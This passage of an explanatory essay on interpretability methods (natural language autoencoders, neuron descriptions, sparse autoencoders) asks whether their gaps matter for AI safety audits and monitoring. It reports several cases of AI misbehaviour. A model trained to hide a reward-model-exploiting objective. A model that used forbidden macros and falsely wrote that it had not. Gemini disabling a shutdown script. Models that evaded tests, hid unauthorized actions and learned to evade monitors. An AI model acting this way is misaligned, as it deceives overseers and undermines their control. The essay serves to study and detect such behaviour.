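$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This loss does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early runs, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on another language model's summaries of text passages, which brings the variance explained to 30–40%. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier style.

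The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance, leaving 20–40% unexplained. Gao and colleagues' formula gives roughly the same range for GPT-4's dictionaries, though the networks and layers differ. To check whether the two models were using a hidden code, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

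An NLA has an advantage over a dictionary with rare concepts. To identify a particular San Francisco coffee shop, a dictionary needs either a separate latent for it or a combination of broader latents that someone recognizes as the shop. An NLA's verbalizer can name the shop because it starts as a copy of a network that already contains information about it. The verbalizer may also pick up information that the network stores nonlinearly, which linear probes and SAEs can miss.

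### What the descriptions omit

An NLA's training loss, like an SAE's, falls only slightly when the NLA includes weak features, even ones that a later layer depends on. The NLA also has to fit everything into about 500 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a clear omission in the NLA's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 during a test in which the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, and the NLA's descriptions of those tokens mentioned the suspicion less often than the responses did. This is partly because the suspicion took up only a small part of a long response, so the sample could miss it. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion left it out.

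The layer an NLA is trained on also affects what it reveals. In one audit, an NLA trained near the middle of a model revealed a hidden concept that one trained at a later layer didn't mention.

Some content may be impossible to put into words. A model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a speculative concern and say it hasn't caused problems in their audits so far. But those audits would probably not reveal the problem unless another method found what the NLA had missed.

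As a positive control, the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations, and the descriptions mentioned testing more often on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The NLA can therefore detect that concept in that form, but the experiment doesn't show how faint a concept it could detect, or whether it would detect one stored differently.

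### What the descriptions invent

NLAs also describe things that aren't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false statements were still related to the text, and statements about general themes were more accurate than names or quotations. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

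Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest looking for statements that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because these were more likely to be true. They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a single statement was true.

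These checks cover only statements about the input, which researchers can compare with the text. Statements about what the network is computing are harder to verify because the verbalizer is a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. If an activation contained "nurse" and "night shift", the description might include "hospital" even if the network had never computed that concept. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that strong probes have the same problem, but no equivalent control exists yet for NLAs.

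Editing a description can test whether the network uses the information in it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that ended in "rabbit", and the description of an earlier activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the network's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description captured, at least in part, something the network used.

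NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits how widely they can be used. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The trained NLA then generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token in a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. NLAs are therefore better suited to close study of a few passages than to monitoring all of a model's traffic, which an SAE or a probe could do.

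### Back to neurons

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in the Anthropic Fellows Program argued that the field had abandoned individual neurons too soon. An MLP layer computes a strength $a_i(x)$ for each of its neurons and multiplies it by a fixed vector $w_i$. Its output is the sum

$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is the network's own calculation, so there is no reconstruction error that could contain missed features. If a neuron-based account of the MLP misses something, it is because someone described the neurons badly or left some out.

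A neuron's strength can be negative, in which case it adds its vector in reverse. Cammarata therefore counts the positive and negative sides, or *poles*, separately. The essay's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B give these estimates:

| Neuron poles | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

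Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even the 2–4% of poles in the last row would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Earlier studies had found far fewer interpretable neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed one function from another in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

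Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the network's output as well as what activates them. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect each time, because it always adds the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, whereas SAEs usually need a new dictionary for each layer.

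### How much do neuron descriptions capture?

With neurons, features can be missed in the descriptions rather than in the reconstruction. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions, written by a language model, of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests. Yet Shone and Dunlap report that an automated description of the "John" neuron's activations doesn't mention John. Someone searching the descriptions for "John" would miss a neuron whose main effect is to produce that name.

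Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured this gap in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. AI agents studied the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
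- A simulation used the description to predict the neuron's strength on each token. The researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted strengths in its place. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- The agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

An accuracy of 95% is less impressive for a neuron that is seldom active. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for passages that don't. The judge would wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it correctly flags, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. The simulation result is the better guide to what the descriptions leave out, and by that measure they miss about a quarter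 of what strongly active neurons do.

Ignoring weak activations leaves another gap. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That rise may be more significant when measured in computing power. If the original loss is 2.0 and ten times as much computing power lowers it by 0.3, a 2.9% rise cancels the benefit of about 36% of the computing power. A short description of a neuron may also omit its rare uses. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that sometimes responds to tornadoes, which a short description could easily leave out.

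### Objections to the neuron view

Several researchers think the claims go too far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that they stretch the word "readable", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. That figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a person could know the main function of every neuron and still not know how millions of them work together.

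*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the same model are trained with a target of 10 to 150 active latents per token. This comparison favors the SAEs, because an SAE's reconstruction may raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. Still, an account with no reconstruction error is of limited use if explaining one token takes hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

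The same post questions the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Once that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model sorts tokens among its experts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or run a planned test of the 90% claim.

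Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford found support for using neurons to describe circuits, but their results depended heavily on the method. In Marks and colleagues' study of verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were far larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work counted the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. When they used the strengths $a_i(x)$ instead, the circuits for Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. These circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. About 200 neurons then accounted for almost all of the model's performance.

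Two hundred neurons is still a lot for choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences built from templates. In another task, small sets of neurons carried single steps of reasoning, such as the step from a city to its state. A group of neurons can therefore represent a concept that no single neuron represents, and someone who examines neurons one at a time could miss it. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, so they can't explain why the attention layers moved information from one token to another.

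The choice of test data is another weakness. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks whether the neuron results would still hold for nonsense text, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. Dictionaries have already failed on this kind of input, as with the request in scrambled capitals that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. A neuron-based account of such input would have no error nodes, but descriptions written from ordinary text might misstate what the neurons were doing, and the reader would have no sign of the mistake.

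Shone and Dunlap report in their second post that adding neurons' vectors to a model's activations steers its behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Their unlearning study, described earlier, also used neurons to find knowledge that a model no longer showed. These results show that many neurons have useful descriptions, but they don't measure how many concepts a complete set of descriptions would still miss.

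### Splitting up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices,

$$W = \sum_c P_c$$

and trains them so that only a few are needed on any one input. Each component is then a candidate for one piece of the network's machinery. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 and tested it on very small networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

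The components add up to the original weights, so the full set leaves nothing out. But there is a gap if the output changes when researchers switch off the components that seem unnecessary for an input. Researchers also have to work out what each component does, as they do with neurons. The method might work well for features that SAEs split or absorb, because it looks for parts that the network uses rather than directions that give a short description of its activations. The published tests on small networks are too limited to show whether this works in a large language model.

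### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it may recover | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised or domain-confined SAE | Rare concepts in a chosen subject | Subjects nobody thought to choose |
| Second SAE trained on the error | Unlearned and hedged features | Absorbed features, which leave no error |
| Matryoshka SAE | General concepts lost to absorption | Rare concepts; small groups may hedge |
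| Matching pursuit encoder | Features whose directions overlap | Concepts that the dictionary lacks or has absorbed |
| Natural language autoencoder | Rare concepts, and perhaps nonlinear ones | Weak features and anything hard to put into words |
| Individual neurons | Whatever an SAE's reconstruction drops from the MLPs | Attention, groups of neurons and poorly described uses |
| Parameter decomposition | Mechanisms that SAEs split or merge | Effects of components wrongly judged unnecessary |

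Because these methods fail for different reasons, researchers can use them to check each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE latents generally supported the NLA's descriptions, though the descriptions were often more specific. Each extra detail could be a concept that the SAE missed or an error in the NLA's description. To find out which, a researcher could train a probe for the detail, using labels that don't come from the NLA, and then remove the probe's direction to see whether the output changes. If the probe works and the output changes as expected, the detail was probably a missed feature.

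## Do the gaps matter more for safety than the features already found?

The gaps matter more when a safety team is trying to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because that requires a method with almost no gaps. A team trying to find out what is wrong with a model can use a method that misses most of what the model represents. Nearly all of interpretability's practical successes so far have been discoveries of particular problems, and none has shown that a large model is free of dangerous features.

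### Assurance and discovery

*Assurance* means establishing that a model has no dangerous feature. *Discovery* means finding at least one feature that reveals a problem. If $F$ is the set of all the network's features and $L$ contains the ones that a method has recovered, the two goals are

$$\text{assurance:}\;\; \forall f \in F,\; f \text{ is harmless} \qquad\qquad \text{discovery:}\;\; \exists f \in L,\; f \text{ reveals a problem}$$

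Researchers can inspect every feature in $L$ and still not know whether a feature outside it is dangerous.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that three features are relevant to some danger, and that a method finds each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all three is $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$, while the chance that it finds at least one is $1 - 0.4^3 = 93.6\%$. The more relevant features there are, the further apart the two figures get:

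| Relevant features | Chance of finding all | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.99% |

The method would need about a 99.95% chance of finding each of 100 relevant features to have a 95% chance of finding them all.

Real gaps are probably not independent, because a dictionary that misses one rare feature will tend to miss others for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the method finds either all three features or none, both chances are 60%, so discovery is much less certain than in the table. Discovery also requires someone to notice the revealing feature among thousands of others and understand what it means.

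Monitoring for a known danger such as deception requires only one good detector, so it doesn't matter if the dictionary has no latent for a coffee shop. But the detector has to work on every input where deception occurs. The brain science latent would be a useful discovery, but it would be a bad monitor because it was inactive on most passages about the brain.

### Why gaps might matter more

*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced the term "enumerative safety" for the hope that researchers could list all of a network's features and so rule out behaviour such as deliberate deception. A single unseen feature is enough to defeat this strictest form of assurance. Current dictionaries fall far short of this standard. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

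Even a complete list of features wouldn't be enough to establish that a model is safe. Researchers would also have to label every feature correctly, including features that respond to the absence of something, and rule out dangerous combinations of harmless features. For example, a model may need to represent both "the user trusts this answer" and "this answer is false" in order to be honest, but it could use the same two features to deceive.

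The gaps may also include the features that matter most for safety. Dictionaries tend to miss rare features, and a model that behaves well almost all the time could have a dangerous feature that is active only in rare situations. Developers could make this worse by training a model to avoid setting off its monitor, because training can succeed by changing the representation until the monitor no longer detects it.

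Rare features have little influence on average, but safety often depends on the worst cases. If a system handles a billion conversations a day, a feature that is active in one out of 10 million will be active in 100 conversations every day. Leaving it out of a dictionary would hardly change the reconstruction error, but the omission could matter for safety, depending on what the model does in those conversations.

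Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave a different reply in a 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, summarized his view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of the field. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception as a narrow aim for the field.

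Nanda accepts that the gaps rule out enumerative safety and concludes that researchers should aim for something else. That seems like good research advice, but the gaps can still cause harm. Developers have to decide whether to release each model, and an audit that finds nothing will influence that decision even if nobody calls it a guarantee.

### A hidden objective that the dictionary missed

The clearest example of a gap that mattered comes from a model with a planted secret. It is a *model organism*, meaning that researchers built a problem into it to study that problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

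The secret concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic's researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They trained the model on the documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, not just that it puts chocolate in every recipe.

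In the earlier audits, success depended on access to the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents do the audit with an SAE. The agents could succeed when the SAE's own training text included the documents about the invented study, but failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. A real auditor often won't know which text to include, and a harmful objective might not come from any particular document.

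Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test harder. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, only on general text. Both used the same layer, just before the middle of the network. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, inspected its activations and wrote a report, which another model graded. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the NLA but no training data found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without the NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

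The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the concept the auditor needed, the reward-model bias that connected them. The calculation with three features may therefore not hold in practice, because it assumed that any one of them would be enough.

The NLA's information about the invented study could have come from its own weights instead of the activation, since it started as a copy of the audited model. Two findings make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias at this layer, and NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. If the descriptions came only from the weights, the layer shouldn't have mattered so much. So the concept was probably a feature that the SAE missed.

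The result has limits as a test of NLAs. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because the older rules undervalued such reports. And when agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, plain text search worked well and the NLA didn't help.

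A success rate of 12–15% is also more useful for discovery than for assurance. If each audit has a 13% chance of success and the audits are independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time. But if an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to have such an objective or not, one failed audit lowers the probability only from 50% to about 47%, and ten failures lower it to about 20%, even if the method never gives a false alarm. Real audits of the same model would probably share blind spots, so ten failures would be weaker evidence than this.

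### Why the features already found might matter more

The case for valuing found features rests on how useful a single discovery can be. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, attributes the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting or steering it, and argues that SAEs remain a powerful way to discover concepts nobody had thought of. Its suggested uses include finding unexpected sources of bias in a model's outputs and unexpected predictors of health.

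This is a good argument for keeping SAEs, and it fits much of the evidence. Nanda agrees that they are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, found features for known and unknown entities. But the hidden-objective audit shows the argument's limit, because reward-model bias was the kind of unknown concept that an SAE ought to reveal. An SAE can reveal a concept its users haven't thought of only if the concept is common enough in the SAE's training text to get a recognizable latent.

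But discovery doesn't depend on SAEs. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions of five such conversations, each involving a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and often before the conversation contained any plausible clue to it. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

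This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found some. The NLA's descriptions were incomplete and sometimes wrong, but that didn't prevent the discovery, because the researchers could check their hypothesis in the data.

A discovery can also make a behaviour look less sinister. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. They also suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, with latents for "ends with 91" active on the original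 problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict, but they didn't think it had planned to deceive anyone. A monitor that only searched the descriptions for "deception" could have raised a misleading alarm.

Shone and Dunlap made similar discoveries with neurons when they applied the neuron-by-neuron comparison from their unlearning study to models in which other researchers had planted problems. Some of the models had backdoors, and others showed *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. The comparison located neurons behind the trained behaviour, which helped an auditor find that behaviour. The method needs the original model, so it works best for problems that fine-tuning introduced.

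### One feature that changed how to read the tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most important example of a feature already found, because it affects the evidence from other safety tests. If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, the test no longer measures how it would behave in ordinary use.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and one that described a real user. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

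The vector came from a single pair of prompts and needed no dictionary. SAEs, despite the effort researchers had put into them, gave no better way to suppress the awareness. The 8% figure isn't exact, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness. Such an edit can also have side effects, so Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider it difficult to prove that evaluation awareness caused a change in behaviour. Even so, one known concept was enough to show that a score of 0% could not be trusted. Discovery has an advantage over assurance here, because one counterexample can overturn a general claim of safety.

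Researchers had a clue in what Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so. They ran it on seven tests of alignment and nine of ability, took NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response, and used another model to judge whether any description referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time.

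By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed any suspicion in its responses. Anthropic gives these figures for particular sets of conversations:

| Conversations | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

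Two checks support the interpretation. In a separate sample of 50 internal coding conversations, the method flagged only two, both about designing tests. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The percentages are hard to interpret. One description out of 50 is enough to flag a response, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 descriptions would flag about 5% of responses. The judge also counted descriptions that just named a benchmark's format, and a model may recognize a familiar kind of coding problem without suspecting that anyone is testing its intentions. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly, as described earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures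 to compare tests rather than to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

They also mention simpler alternatives, such as a linear probe or asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Asking might prompt the model to work out an answer it hadn't considered earlier, and a deceptive model might lie. These concerns about asking are reasonable, but they don't show that an NLA would do better than a probe.

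In a more worrying case, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview during training to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but the model's written reasoning didn't. A careful reader could have caught the cheating from the false line in the program, but the descriptions added evidence about why the line was there.

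### Does usefulness on real tasks settle the question?

The DeepMind team thinks researchers should judge a method by what it achieves, regardless of what it leaves out. They spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given level of sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they learned little from this, because they couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They also saw no sign that the remaining error would go away.

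They now choose a *proxy task*, a test they can run on today's models that tracks a larger safety goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a suitable proxy task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. They try simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only if these fail.

SAEs did poorly on several tasks of this kind. In work published in 2025, the team used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. It expected a classifier based on a few interpretable latents to work better on unfamiliar kinds of request than an ordinary linear probe, which might rely on accidental features of its training examples. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results on unlearning were similarly poor. The team reduced its work on SAEs because the benefits didn't seem to justify the field's level of investment,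 though it did not consider them useless.

A result like this could come from a gap in the dictionary. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including those the SAE fails to reconstruct, while a classifier built on latents can use only what the dictionary captures. The result could also come from limiting the classifier to a few latents when harmful intent is spread across many. The comparison shows which tool to use for detecting harmful intent, but it doesn't explain why the other one failed.

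Other comparisons depend on the details of the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers built on SAE latents did better than classifiers that read the activation at the last token. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens. This reduced the apparent advantage of SAE classifiers that also used all the tokens, so part of that advantage had come from reading the whole text rather than from the SAE's dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this doesn't explain every disagreement between the studies, which also differed in their models, data and classifiers.

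The largest difference the survey reports is in steering. On a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

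Monitoring can also use known concepts without a dictionary. *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it in real time. A team that wants to detect reward hacking doesn't have to wait for a dictionary that covers everything else.

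*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with methods that skip it. The essay predicts that research that produces understanding but no immediate gain will disappear as a result. It also faults NLAs because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps.

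Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs and want some researchers to continue it, but they think too many already prefer it. They would also welcome a complicated method if someone showed that it worked on a task, not just that it lowered reconstruction error.

The more serious problem for studying gaps is that proxy tasks have gaps too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A task can measure only the failures its designers thought to include, so a good score doesn't rule out others.

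Still, proxy tasks can provide a detection rate, which reconstruction error can't. Researchers plant a hidden objective and count how often auditors find it. A failed search is hard to interpret without a detection rate, so the 12–15% success rate is useful even though it is low. It applies to real models only to the extent that their problems resemble the planted one. A model organism with a documented list of 52 biases may be easier to diagnose than a model whose bad tendencies have no single source, but it may be harder than one that nobody has trained to conceal anything.

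### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in a similar direction. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on how models think at other levels of detail. A complete account of how networks work is no longer its main aim.

Lindsey's reasons are more about new needs than the size of the gaps. One is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take,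 and investigators need to work out why.

An investigation of this kind is close to pure discovery. The investigators know that something went wrong and when, so they can study a few passages closely, test their explanation in other ways, and tolerate a method that misses a great deal. Monitoring can tolerate fewer misses. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. As models put less of their reasoning into words, developers will have fewer independent ways to notice what such a monitor has missed. The shift away from complete explanations could therefore make some gaps more important, even though it makes the total number of missing features less relevant.

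### When the missing concept is the danger

In all these cases, the danger was something the model represented. A model can also be dangerous because it lacks a distinction its task requires, and even a perfect search for harmful features will not reveal this problem.

A coding agent could be unsafe even if every feature in it were harmless. Suppose its activations are the same for a live database and a test copy, so it must treat them alike, and 2% of the databases it has to clear are live. It can delete without asking, which destroys data in every live case, or it can always ask for confirmation, which interrupts people unnecessarily 98% of the time. Adjusting how cautious it is only moves it between these two kinds of mistake.

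Assurance therefore requires developers to show both that a model has no dangerous features and that it represents and uses the distinctions its job depends on. Enumerative safety leaves out the second requirement, which is easier in one respect because developers know the job and can list at least some of those distinctions. They can then test for each one with probes and with pairs of situations that differ only in that respect, without needing a complete dictionary of features.

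Confirmed cases are scarce. The Hex-playing system that often wasted moves on dead cells is one of the better candidates, but its failure could only make it play badly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe the nearest example from safety research, an investigation of shutdown resistance in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. It learned that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer before it had finished, and that it could disable the script responsible. It sometimes did so, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

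The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, though its behavior looks like self-protection. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Gemini had therefore lacked a clear instruction about which goal came first, not the concept of priority. If it had continued to disable the script despite that instruction, the researchers would have had to consider whether it couldn't represent that priority or understood it and resisted anyway.

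Those two problems need different remedies. A model that lacks a distinction needs training data that teaches the distinction, while one that understands the instruction and resists needs changes to its goals and closer control in the meantime. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Developers would need a rigorous account of why it did so before they could get an appropriate response. Finding a single concealment feature that was active while the model wrote the flaw would point towards intent. To show that the model was merely confused, investigators would need evidence that no such feature was active, so they would have to know how often their method misses one.
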